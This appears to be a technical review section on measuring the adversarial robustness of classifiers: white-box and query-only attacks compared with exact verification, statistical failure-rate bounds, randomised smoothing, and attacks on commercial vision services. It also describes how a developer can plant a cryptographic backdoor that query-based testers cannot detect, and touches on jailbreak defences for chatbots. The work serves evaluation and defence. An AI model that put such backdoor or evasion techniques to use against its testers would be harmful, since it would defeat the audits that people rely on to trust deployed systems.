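| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all seven for each image | 4% | 2% |
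| PGD | 11% | 19% |
| DeepFool | 22% | 6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 18% | 11% |
| Brendel & Bethge | 19% | 509% |
| FGSM | 44% | 32% |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 1,207% |

No single attack was best on both datasets, but where one failed, another usually succeeded. The combined error was larger for adversarially trained networks than for normally trained ones of the same design in all six cases. It averaged about 5% versus 3% on MNIST, and 3.6% versus 1.7% on CIFAR-10.

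These figures leave out the cases that the verifier couldn't solve to optimality within its time limit, which were 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. For one CIFAR-10 network they were 44%. If the unsolved cases are also harder for attacks, the true errors are larger.

The 509% error for the Brendel & Bethge attack, a white-box method that follows the decision boundary, probably comes from its settings. With fewer steps but a learning rate 100 times higher, its error on CIFAR-10 fell to 51%. So even with access to the weights, a tester who chooses the wrong settings can overestimate the radius several times. Comparing several attacks is a simple way to notice this.

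Marro and Lombardi also tried to correct the attacks' errors. They fitted a line that predicts the exact radius from the combined attacks' distance, placed so that only 1% of true radii should fall below it. On images left out of the fit, an average of 0.9% to 4.1% of true radii fell below the line, depending on the network and the attack settings. The prediction therefore comes close to being a lower bound for 99% of images. But fitting the line requires exact radii, and therefore access to the weights. A line fitted to one network also may not suit another, since the combined attacks' error ranged from 0.3% to 8.8% across the 18 networks.

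### Query-only searches against exact radii

Uniform noise gave distances about 5 times the radius on MNIST and 13 times on CIFAR-10. Using 8,000 random draws per noise level instead of 200 reduced the mean distance by only 17% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10.

Noise still gives some information about which images are more robust. On CIFAR-10, a linear function of the noise distances accounted for 91% of the variation in the exact radii, although the distances were far too large. On MNIST, it accounted for only 62%. A tester could therefore use noise to rank images roughly on some networks, but not to estimate the radius.

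*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) compares more capable query-only searches with exact radii. The models add up the outputs of many decision trees, and a mixed-integer program computes the exact radius. The query-only searches are Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, which use labels, and Cube, a random search that uses scores. The paper also introduces LT-Attack, a white-box attack that moves from one combination of tree leaves to a neighbouring one. The table shows mean L-infinity distances, with all inputs rescaled to between 0 and 1.

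| Data and training | Exact | LT-Attack | Cube | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (10 features), standard | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.530 | 0.256 | 0.258 |
| HIGGS (28 features), standard | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0.155 |
| Fashion-MNIST, robust | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.101 | 0.154 | 0.254 |
| MNIST, standard | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.195 |
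| MNIST, robust | 0.270 | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.389 | 0.513 |

On the standard MNIST model, Cube's mean distance is 4 times the exact mean distance, HopSkipJump's is 8 times and Sign-OPT's is 14 times. On the robustly trained model, their mean distances are 10%, 44% and 90% above the exact one, respectively.

This difference distorts comparisons between models. Robust training increased the true radius on MNIST by a factor of about 19, from 0.014 to 0.270, but Sign-OPT's estimate increased by a factor of only 2.6 and HopSkipJump's by 3.3. A label-only tester would rank the two models correctly but greatly underestimate the gap between them, because the attacks greatly overestimate the standard model's radius. On the breast cancer data, the order of the methods changes, and Cube is the worst by far. The errors can also be much larger in other norms. On the standard MNIST model, Sign-OPT's mean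 distance is 28 times the exact one in L2 and 110 times in L1.

The comparison is not quite even. Zhang and colleagues report running time instead of query budgets, and the two label-only searches each started from one adversarial example, while Cube had 20. Some averages from exact verification also cover fewer inputs, such as 50 instead of 500 for the standard MNIST model.

Tree ensembles are also unusually difficult for label-only searches. Their output is constant within boxes and jumps at the edges, so the decision boundary consists of flat pieces at right angles to each other. A search that follows this boundary can reach a corner where every small move increases the distance from the original input, even though another piece nearby is closer to that input. Neural networks usually have smoother boundaries, so the errors may be smaller for them.

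No published work seems to have tested HopSkipJump, Square Attack or Monte Carlo tree search against exact radii on neural networks. Such a test would be easy to run, since Marro and Lombardi released their networks along with the exact and approximate adversarial examples. For tree search, the closest check is an MNIST image of a 4, for which Wu and colleagues found an upper bound of 2.84 and a lower bound of 0.012. That gap is too wide to show how close the upper bound is to the exact radius.

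### How far verifiers reach

The annual competition for neural network verifiers gives an idea of the networks they now attempt. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with fast bounds calculated on a graphics card. Its developers also proposed several of the image benchmarks:

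- CIFAR-100 networks with 17 and 19 convolutional layers, with 100 seconds per image
- a similar network for 64-by-64 colour images in 200 classes, also with 100 seconds per image
- two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, with two or three layers and about 60% accuracy

Another benchmark uses VGG16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters. The benchmark's tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values.

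The size of the networks in the competition can make verifiers seem more capable than they are. Each task is to decide whether a property holds within a preset region, and a tool can time out without an answer. Finding a radius would take several such tasks. For the transformers, the preset distance is 1/255, so a proof covers only changes of one step on the usual 256-level scale. The developers also removed the images that a simple method could verify and those for which a strong attack (PGD with 1,000 restarts) found an adversarial example.

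Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Rounding is a particular difficulty because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues therefore tightened the rules for 2026. A claimed adversarial example must lie exactly within the permitted region, and it refutes another tool's proof only if the reference software also gives the wrong output with no tolerance applied. Even so, an "exact" radius may still differ slightly from that of the running system.

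Faster verifiers compute a lower bound on the radius instead of its exact value. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) replaces every undecided ReLU with its triangle relaxation, without splitting any. On ten MNIST images, PGD's upper bounds were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the resulting lower bounds for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, they were 1.5 to 2 times as large. In Marro and Lombardi's tests, PGD's bounds were only 11% and 19% above the exact radius. This suggests that most of such a gap comes from the lower bound, though their tests used different networks.

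All of these tools need the weights. A tester with only queries could train a substitute model and verify that instead, but the result would be the substitute's radius.

### Yardsticks for larger networks

For most networks in use, the best available reference for the robustness radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example anyone has found. *AttackBench* (2024) scores gradient-based attacks by how close they come to the optimal solution, allowing each the same maximum number of forward and backward passes through the model. The optimum is unknown for large networks, so the benchmark instead uses the smallest distance found by any of the attacks.

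Marro and Lombardi's results give a rough idea of the error in this substitute. If the best known distance is 0.020 and a query-only search returns 0.026, its result is 30% too high by that measure. If the best known distance is itself 4% above the radius, the result is 35% above the radius. The error affects all methods equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. It could be much larger on big networks, where there are no exact radii to check against.

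*AttackBench* also found implementation problems that kept many attacks from finding better solutions, or from running at all. Published comparisons between query-only and white-box methods can therefore favour whichever method is better implemented. Brendel and colleagues describe their Boundary Attack as competitive with the best gradient-based attacks on tasks such as ImageNet, though it needed far more queries.

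The evidence on adversarially trained networks comes mainly from fixed-size attacks. Square Attack fell well short of AutoAttack in Djilani and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, while RIBA matched PGD in a small test on CIFAR-10. PGD is a weaker benchmark than AutoAttack, so the ImageNet results deserve more weight.

### When white-box attacks fail

White-box attacks can also overestimate the robustness radius. Some defences use gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to the attack but leaves the decision boundary close to the input. The attack then stops early or goes in the wrong direction, and a query-only search may find a smaller perturbation.

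If a defence multiplies the linear model's score, 3a + 4b − 10, by 100 before turning it into a probability, the score at (4, 2) becomes 1,000 and the probability of "positive" differs from 1 by about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds this difference to zero, so the computed gradient of the probability is zero and FGSM doesn't move the input. The label still changes on the same line, so RayS, which uses only labels, would find the L-infinity radius of 1.43 as easily as on the undefended model.

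A white-box tester can get around this defence by taking the gradient of the raw score, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does, but must first suspect a problem. Carlini and colleagues mention that later attacks defeated seven defences accepted at one machine learning conference in 2018.

RayS exposed weaknesses that PGD had missed in some defended models, which shows that white-box attacks do fail in practice. Chen explains that RayS directly minimises the distance to the boundary, whereas the usual attacks try to maximise the model's error within a preset distance.

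The choice of query-only method matters just as much. Chen's tests included three methods that use only labels. For one model, Sign-OPT gave an average boundary distance of 0.175 and a robust accuracy of 87.1%, HopSkipJump gave 0.048 and 70.0%, and RayS gave 0.030 and 44.5%. A tester who used only Sign-OPT would have reported a distance almost six times the one RayS found.

AutoAttack runs three gradient-based attacks and Square Attack, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Square Attack is usually weaker than the others when gradients are informative, but it is included because it can still succeed when they are not. A tester estimating a radius can likewise run both kinds of attack and keep the smallest distance.

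If a query-only search finds a closer adversarial example than a white-box attack does, that is strong evidence that the white-box attack has failed, because someone with the weights can also run any query-only search. The white-box attack is expected to find the closer example, but that result doesn't rule out masking, because both searches may have missed the nearest one.

### Defences that inflate the estimate

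Other defences target the queries by adding noise to the model's answers, or by changing the answers when its confidence is low. Low confidence is a convenient trigger because searches for small perturbations send many inputs close to the decision boundary, where few ordinary inputs lie. These defences make a search need more queries, so the smallest perturbation it finds within a fixed number of queries can be larger even though the boundary hasn't moved.

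Suppose the linear model adds random noise to its score whenever the score is between −2 and 2, and then returns the label. The L2 radius at (4, 2) is 2. Along the shortest path to the boundary, the answers are unreliable at distances between 1.6 and 2.4. A tester who accepts a new label only if it never changes on repeated queries would report 2.4, which is 20% too high. A tester who accepts a single "negative" answer at 1.7 would report a distance that is too low.

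Repeated queries can remove this noise. If the noise is equally likely to raise or lower the score, the more frequent label is still the original model's label on each side of the boundary. But the number of queries needed rises steeply near the boundary. With normally distributed noise, a point whose score is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation gets the correct label 54% of the time, and the tester needs about 420 queries for the majority to be right with 95% probability. A search with a budget of 10,000 queries could check only about 24 such points. Halving the score quadruples the number of queries needed per point.

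Repeating a query doesn't help if the service always gives the same noisy answer to the same input. The noise is then part of the model, and it may have created new adversarial examples closer to the original input. The deployed system then has a different radius from the model behind it, and the auditor has to decide which one to report.

A defence that changes only the scores is easier to handle, because it doesn't affect a label-only search. If a score-based search finds a much larger distance than a label-only one on the same images, the scores are probably misleading.

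Some defences do alter the radius by changing the outputs near the boundary. Marro and Lombardi propose Counter-Attack, which runs an attack on every incoming input and flags the input if its label can change within a distance ε. A person or a slower model then handles the flagged inputs. If the attack is exact, no one can change the label within ε without triggering a flag, because the original input is within ε of the altered one.

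The measured radius then depends on whether a flag counts as a changed answer. With ε = 0.5 in the linear example, the nearest flagged input is at distance 1.5, and the nearest unflagged input with the wrong label is just beyond 2.5. An auditor would therefore report 1.5 if flags count and 2.5 if only wrong labels do. Either figure would be correct for the system as a whole, but the guarantee requires exact verification of every input, which is practical only for small networks. If Counter-Attack uses an ordinary attack instead of exact verification, it can miss inputs that it should have flagged.

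## Statistical guarantees from queries, and proofs of their limits

Exact verifiers can prove a lower bound on the radius because they use the model's weights. A tester who sees only the model's answers, and assumes nothing about how it behaves on inputs that weren't queried, cannot prove a useful lower bound. The tester can still bound how often random changes to an input alter the label. The tester can also build a voting system around the model and use queries to establish a lower bound on that system's radius, at any confidence level below 100%.

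### Two classifiers with the same answers

Suppose a tester has sent a finite number of queries to a classifier f, including the original input x. Within any positive distance of x, however small, there is an input z that the tester did not query. Let f′ be a classifier that gives z a different label from x and agrees with f everywhere else. The tester would get the same answers from f′ and reach the same conclusion, but the radius of f′ at x is no larger than the distance chosen for z. Any positive lower bound that the tester derives from the answers alone is therefore false for some classifier that would have given those answers.

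Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because f and f′ give the same answers and so lead to the same next query. Scores don't help either, since f′ can return the same scores as f at every queried input. *TamperNN* (2019), a paper on detecting changes to deployed networks, calls two models indistinguishable on a set of queries when they give the same label as each other on every query in the set.

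The distance between two different digital images cannot be arbitrarily small. A 28-by-28 greyscale image with 256 levels per pixel has at most 1,568 nearest neighbours, each differing from it by one level in one pixel. If a tester queries them all and the label never changes, the L2 radius must be at least √2/255, or 0.0055. Checking every pair of one-level changes takes another 1.2 million queries and, if the label still never changes, raises the bound to 0.0068. Checking every triple takes another 640 million and raises it to 0.0078. The adversarial examples that HopSkipJump found on MNIST had a median distance of about 1.5.

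### Assuming a type of model

An assumption about the model can allow a larger lower bound. The theory section used a Lipschitz constant, which requires scores, but labels are enough if the tester knows that the boundary is a straight line. In the linear example, (5, 3), (5, 1), (3, 3) and (3, 1) are the corners of a square centred on (4, 2), and all four are positive. A straight line cannot cut into the square without cutting off a corner, so the whole square is positive, including the circle of radius 1 inside it. These four label queries prove that the L2 radius is at least 1. Twelve queries at the corners of a regular polygon, each just under 2 from the centre, raise the bound to about 1.93.

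This method becomes weaker in high dimensions. For a linear model with 784-pixel inputs, a tester could query the points at distance R in both directions along each axis. If all 1,568 labels match the original, the tester can prove a lower bound of only R/28 on the robustness radius.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies this kind of certification in general. A "witness set" is a set of points whose labels reveal, for any classifier in a given class, whether an input has an adversarial example. Suitable witness sets make certification possible with a finite number of queries, but for some simple classes the number needed is unbounded. The linear example suggests why, since the tester may need more and more corners as the line gets closer to touching the circle. The paper also considers a more tolerant definition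 of certification, which makes more classes certifiable but still leaves some simple ones impossible to certify.

The square's corners would prove nothing about a deep network, because its boundary can bend between them.

### Bounding a failure rate

Without such an assumption, a tester can make a weaker claim about probability. Suppose a random change to the input alters the label with probability f. The chance of seeing no label change in N independent draws is (1 − f)^N, or about e^(−Nf) when f is small. This chance is below q if f is greater than ln(1/q)/N. So after N draws with no label change, the tester can say with confidence 1 − q that f is below ln(1/q)/N. With N = 10,000 and q = 0.05, the bound is 0.0003.

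If some draws fail, the Clopper-Pearson method gives an exact interval for the failure probability from the binomial distribution. For example, three failures in 10,000 draws give an upper limit of about 0.0008 on that probability at 95% confidence. Neither calculation assumes anything about the model, but both require independent draws from a fixed distribution. The result applies only to that distribution.

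A low failure rate gives very little information about the radius. Suppose a tester draws points uniformly from an L2 ball in 784 dimensions, and a flat decision boundary passes halfway between the centre and the edge. The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside a smaller ball with √(1 − ¼), or 0.866, times the radius. Its share of the volume is therefore at most 0.866⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁴⁹. The tester would almost certainly see no failures, although the true radius is only half that of the ball.

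10,000 draws would have a 95% chance of finding a failure only if the flat boundary lay within about 12% of the ball's radius from the centre. A tester who assumes a flat boundary could use this distance as a lower bound, but a small adversarial region could be much closer. The same effect explains why uniform noise did so badly in Marro and Lombardi's comparison with exact radii.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses the same formula for the number of tests needed. Detecting a failure of rate ε with probability 1 − η takes ln(1/η)/ε random queries, or about 3 million to detect a one-in-a-million failure with 95% probability. Failures can also be more common in use than in testing. One of his examples is a self-driving car that was hardly tested in snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. If a dangerous condition occurs in 1 in 100,000 tests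 but in 20% of real use, his theorem implies that no method based on 10,000 random tests can keep its expected error in the estimated risk below 4.5 percentage points for both a model that always fails in that condition and one that never does.

Srivastava also considers testers who choose their queries adaptively. In his construction, a random hash function decides which inputs fail, so each new query has the same probability ε of failing, whatever the tester has learned. The chance of finding a failure in m queries is at most mε, and an adaptive search does no better than random draws. The attacks in earlier sections do better than random draws on ordinary models because adversarial examples there lie beyond a boundary that a search can follow, rather than being scattered at random.

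### RoMA: extrapolating to rare failures

Counting becomes expensive when failures are rare. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, try to avoid this by extrapolating from the model's scores. Their method, Robustness Measurement and Assessment, works as follows:

1. It draws random changes to an image, usually 1,000, within an L-infinity distance ε.
2. For each changed image, it records the highest confidence that the model gives to any class other than the original.
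3. It tests whether these confidences follow a normal distribution. If not, it applies the Box-Cox transformation, which raises them to a power chosen to make them look normal, and tests again.
4. If they pass, it uses the normal curve to calculate how often the confidence would exceed a threshold, such as 60%. If they fail twice, it returns no result.

In one example, 10,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image had a mean wrong-class confidence of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the method gave the image a robustness score of about 96%.

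The model has a serious weakness that this score doesn't show. According to the same normal curve, about half of the noisy copies give a wrong class more than 50% confidence, which means the label has changed. RoMA excludes most of these errors because Levy and Katz count only misclassifications above the threshold. They argue that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low. A tester interested in the radius would probably need only a few random draws to show that it is at most 0.04.

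The extrapolation also assumes normality, which the samples cannot confirm. Levy and Katz write that the normality test guarantees the soundness of the score, but passing such a test means only that it found no departure from normality. Among 1,000 samples, about one should lie more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the samples provide almost no information about the tail beyond that point, where the rare failures would be. The raw confidences passed the test for only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With the transformation, RoMA returned a score for about 90% of the images at ε = 0.04.

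At that distance, the average failure rate ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. The difference is useful to know, but the test used 10 million queries, and simple counting could have measured average rates this large.

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with Exact Count, which divides the input space into safe and unsafe regions and computes the failure rate exactly. On the six small networks where Exact Count finished, the two methods agreed to within 1 percentage point. But these networks had failure rates between 10.6% and 95%, so the comparison doesn't test RoMA on rare failures. Counting the failures in 10,000 random samples would estimate any of these rates with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. For five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, RoMA gave scores of 97% to 99% in under 16 minutes. Exact Count ran out of time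 after 24 hours, so it couldn't be used to check those scores.

### From one input to a certificate

*gRoMA* (2023) extends the method from single inputs to whole output categories by averaging the scores of randomly chosen inputs. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose using both tools to certify systems for regulators. A public authority would set an acceptable failure rate and the kinds of input change to cover. The developer would then have to show that the system's failure rate is below that limit. Their example applies aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour to an automatic braking system.

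The proposal relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average without assuming a normal distribution. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the chance that the true mean exceeds the observed average by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Levy and Perl note that a developer can use this to calculate the sample size in advance. A margin of t = 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, each with its own RoMA run. Counting failures directly would require 4.6 billion draws with no failures. These figures are for a failure rate per input. A camera that takes 30 frames per second produces 108,000 inputs an hour, so an hourly limit of 10⁻⁹ would require a much lower rate per frame.

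The rate of failure under random changes is a sensible measure of accidental risk, but not of the risk from an attacker. Levy and Katz compare random failures to jet engine failures, which regulators accept if they are rare enough, and argue that an aircraft is more likely to encounter a scratched lens than a malicious image. But an attacker doesn't draw changes at random, so a failure region with a volume of 10⁻⁴⁹ is still dangerous if a search can find it. Levy and Perl say that their certificate doesn't cover attackers. They also warn that random sampling could miss a narrow region of failures and so certify an unsafe system.

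### Sampling around many images

*Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, by Downing and Bultan, presents MuL2, a tool that samples around many images at once and counts the misclassifications and the different pairs of classes that the model confuses. MuL2 samples only the surface of each L2 ball, which makes little difference in high dimensions because most of the volume is near the surface. In a 784-dimensional ball of radius 4, for example, about 86% of the volume is more than 3.99 from the centre.

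Any sampling method of this kind has two practical problems. The first is that most pixels in an MNIST image are at one end of their allowed range, so nearly every random point in the ball has illegal pixel values. When MuL2 ignored the limits while drawing samples, it had to reject 100% of them, to two decimal places. Moving illegal values back to the limit avoids the rejections, but the samples are then no longer uniform, so the share that fails no longer measures a share of the ball's volume. The second problem is that balls around images of different classes can overlap. Downing and Bultan don't count label changes in these overlaps, because the label has to change somewhere between the two images.

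In two hours of sampling around the same 1,000 MNIST images at radius 4, MuL2 found 10,798 misclassifications in the network LeNet-1 and 554 in LeNet-5. This is reasonable evidence that random changes of that size cause errors more often in LeNet-1. Each misclassification also gives an upper bound of 4 on the radius at its image. But MuL2 doesn't calculate a confidence limit on the failure rate, and the counts don't show which network has the larger radii. PROVERO, an earlier tool that Downing and Bultan describe, uses samples to test whether the rate is above or below a threshold, but doesn't account for the limits on pixel values.

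### Failure rates of language models

Levy and colleagues applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, that were trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced words with similar ones, up to 1,000 times per sentence. The better version kept the correct label with more than 50% confidence for 97.2% of the changed sentences. Its confidences passed the normality test for 81.6% of the sentences.

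In a second test, Levy and colleagues replaced single letters to imitate typing errors, and the confidences failed the normality test even after the transformation. The estimates from 500 sentences were still close to the exact values, at 94.44% against 94.61% for one version and 93.94% against 93.84% for the other. They could calculate the exact values because there are few enough single-letter changes to try them all. If none of those changes alters a sentence's label, trying them all also proves that at least two letters must be replaced to alter it.

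For chatbots, the usual question is how often the model gives a harmful answer. *Lumos* (2025) describes a certificate based on N independent prompts from a chosen distribution and a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of good answers. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of answers are safe, a tester needs 299 prompts without a failure. The result applies to prompts drawn from that distribution and doesn't rule out a harmful answer to a carefully designed prompt.

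*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt when it samples its words at random. The algorithm searches the tree of possible continuations for harmful branches, and can prove a lower bound on this probability even when the probability is extremely small. Like an upper bound on the radius, this lower bound proves that a weakness exists but not that the model is safe. The search also uses the model's internal features, so a tester with only queries could not run it.

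### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound on a robustness radius without knowing the model's weights, but the bound applies to a different classifier built from that model. This classifier makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation s to each entry of each copy, and returns the label that the original model gives most often.

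Let p be a lower confidence limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and let F be the standard normal distribution function. If p is greater than one half, the L2 radius of the voting system is at least

s · F⁻¹(p)

The proof identifies the model whose vote is easiest to overturn among all those that give the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies. This model has a flat boundary at a distance of s · F⁻¹(p) from the input. Moving the input a distance d straight towards that boundary lowers the share to F(F⁻¹(p) − d/s), which stays above one half until d reaches s · F⁻¹(p). The share falls no faster for any other model with the same p.

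In the linear example, the input (4, 2) is 2 away from the boundary. With s = 1, the share of positive votes is F(2), or 97.7%, and the formula gives a radius of exactly 2. A tester has to estimate that share from a finite number of votes. If 9,772 out of 10,000 are positive, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 97.2%, which gives a radius of 1.91.

This is consistent with the argument about indistinguishable classifiers. If a classifier differs from the original at a single point, its own radius may be tiny, but the noisy copies almost never land on that point, so the vote stays the same. The noise also limits how fast the vote can change, because F⁻¹ of the winning share changes by at most 1/s per unit of distance. The tester knows this Lipschitz constant without seeing the weights because it follows from the noise the tester chose.

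The certificate therefore applies only to the voting system and gives no bound on the radius of the underlying model. An auditor who runs the votes in a laboratory has not certified a service that answers each customer with one call to the model. The guarantee holds only if the service itself adds noise and counts votes for every input. The certificate also does not show that the winning label is correct, only that small changes to the input will not alter it. At 99.9% confidence per image, up to one certificate in 1,000 may be false on average.

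### The cost of voting

The certified radius grows slowly with the number of votes, even if they are unanimous. After N unanimous votes, the lower limit at confidence 0.999 is p = 0.001^(1/N).

| Unanimous votes | Lower limit p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50s |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46s |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20s |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81s |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35s |

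A tester limited to 100,000 queries per image thus cannot certify a radius above about 3.8s, however robust the system is. When the vote is less one-sided, most of these queries add little. If 90% of the votes agree, a tester can certify a radius of 1.26s with 100,000 queries and 1.11s with 1,000, so using a hundredth of the queries reduces the radius by only 12%.

Increasing s raises the limit but makes the images harder to classify. With s = 0.25, 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.95. The noise itself has an L2 length of about 14 on a 32-by-32 colour image and 97 on a 224-by-224 one. A model trained only on clean images will often misclassify such noisy copies, which divides the votes and leaves little or nothing to certify.

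Denoised smoothing, which Salman and others introduced in 2020, addresses this problem for models that the tester cannot retrain. A separate network removes noise from each copy before the model classifies it. The proof treats the denoiser and the model as a single classifier, so it doesn't require the weights of either. A poor denoiser can split the votes and shrink the certified radius, but it doesn't invalidate the certificate.

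SmoothLLM applies a similar idea to chatbots by randomly changing characters in several copies of a prompt and combining the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the attacker's added text have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing a small probability that the attack still works, which a tester estimates from validation data. The guarantee is more realistic but depends on future attacks resembling those in the data. Randomised smoothing with normal noise needs no such assumption about the attacker.

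### How many queries an attacker needs

Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, ask how many label queries it takes to match an attacker who knows the model exactly. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the data distribution and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. After sending q queries, the attacker must choose a rule that moves every input by at most ε. The attack succeeds if the rule causes at least half as many errors as the best possible rule. The query complexity is the smallest q that allows success with 99% probability over the choice of training examples.

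Their bound comes from counting. With two classes, each query has two possible answers, so q queries can produce at most 2^q different sets of answers and lead to at most 2^q different rules. Let π be the largest probability that any single rule, fixed in advance, succeeds against a newly trained classifier. For the attacker to succeed with probability 1 − κ, 2^q · π must be at least 1 − κ, which gives

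q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/π)

Głuch and Urbanke describe this as measuring the entropy of the decision boundary, meaning how unpredictable the boundary is to someone who doesn't know the training data. If no fixed rule works against more than one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the classifiers that training might produce, the attacker needs about 100 queries.

They apply the bound to two artificial tasks. In one, the classes are two parallel line segments of length m in the plane, and the classifier copies the label of the nearest of 2m training points. Each part of the boundary depends only on the few training points nearby, so learning about one part reveals little about the rest, and the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to m. This result applies to an attacker who must come close to the best possible rule, rather than just reach half of its errors. If the boundary were a straight line, two binary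 searches would locate it, regardless of m.

The other task is to tell apart two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, in d dimensions. A network with quadratic activations learns an ellipsoid as its decision boundary. In an earlier experiment with 500 dimensions, such a network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, but changing inputs by about 0.18 could make it misclassify half of them. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries an attack needs grows at least in proportion to d for a simplified version of the network's errors, and conjecture that the same holds for the network itself. An ellipsoid has about d² parameters, so they expect about d² queries to be enough for an attack.

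A third result uses a model's accuracy to derive a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs. Suppose an attacker with full knowledge can cause errors on a share η of the inputs, the ordinary error rate is δ, and errors do not tend to fall in the same places each time the model is trained. The attacker then needs at least about log₂(η/3δ) queries. For η = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻²⁰, the bound is only 64 queries, far fewer than label-only attacks normally use on a single image.

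For certain learning algorithms, these theorems rule out an attack that uses few queries and works across a whole distribution. They don't rule out finding an adversarial example for one particular image, because the attacker in the proofs must choose a rule for changing all inputs before seeing which one to change. The theorems are therefore compatible with the success of the attacks in earlier sections, which use thousands of queries around each image. The theorems also give no lower bound on the radius. A boundary that is hard for an attacker to learn from queries is equally hard for a tester to learn, so a failed search is weaker evidence of safety.

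### Backdoors that queries cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that lets anyone with a secret key change the label of any input by altering the input slightly. Testers without the key cannot find a single input on which the model behaves differently from an honest one. This is much worse than the failure of f′ in the first argument of this section, which occurs at only one unqueried point and which nobody would train a model to have.

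A simplified version uses a pseudorandom function, which combines an input with a secret key to produce output that no efficient program without the key can tell from random. The developer reserves the lowest bit of 128 pixels, and the model uses the function to compute a 128-bit code from the rest of the image. If the reserved bits match the code, the model returns a label the developer chose. Otherwise it behaves normally. Someone with the key can make any image match by changing each of the 128 pixels by at most one level, so for practically every image the L-infinity radius is at most 1/255 and the L2 radius at most 0.044.

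Without the key, a tester has about a 2⁻¹²⁸ (3 × 10⁻³⁹) chance of triggering the backdoor with any one query, so even a trillion queries would almost certainly miss it. The scores don't help, because they are the same as an honest model's until the code matches. Gradient estimates and boundary searches would therefore return the honest model's radius, which could be hundreds of times too large.

Goldwasser and her co-authors use digital signatures for the version of the backdoor that applies to any classifier, so that even someone who sees several triggered inputs cannot create new ones. Digital signatures and pseudorandom functions both exist if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them. For one training method, random Fourier features, the backdoor is hidden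 even from someone who has the weights. That result needs the stronger assumption that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve.

Srivastava proves a related result for triggers that someone creates after training. The proof assumes trapdoor one-way functions, which are easy to invert only for someone who has a secret. Under this assumption, a model can behave dangerously on every input it receives in use, while an efficient tester without the secret has almost no chance of distinguishing it from a safe model.

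These proofs rule out any efficient query-only test that certifies the radius of every possible model, including those from dishonest developers. They don't show that ordinary training produces such triggers. In ordinary models, query-only searches routinely find close adversarial examples, and where exact radii are available, the best searches sometimes come near them. A tester who trusts the developer can reasonably treat the distance found by such a search as an estimate of the radius, but it is not a lower bound.

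Randomised smoothing works even on a model with a backdoor. If the backdoor is triggered by a code in the lowest bits of the pixels, noise scrambles those bits, so the noisy copies almost never match the code. More generally, the proof holds for any fixed model, because the votes on noisy copies of the clean image limit how much the vote can change nearby. The proof does not cover a service that gives different answers to different customers or changes its answers after a certain date.

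## Tests of deployed systems and their use in audits

Researchers have found adversarial examples for most of the images they tried on commercial vision services, in some tests with about 20 queries per image. Each example proves an upper bound on the radius of the live service, including any preprocessing by the provider. However, most of these tests stopped at the first success within a preset distance, so they show that many radii are below 0.05 or 0.1 in L-infinity, but not how far below.

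### Tests on commercial vision services

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels the contents of images. Google didn't publish the full list of labels. For each image, the service returned a list of varying length, with confidence scores that didn't add up to one. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and moved it step by step towards a picture of skiers, while keeping "dog" among the returned labels. The final image looks like the skiers and is within an L-infinity distance of 0.1 of the skiers picture, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%.

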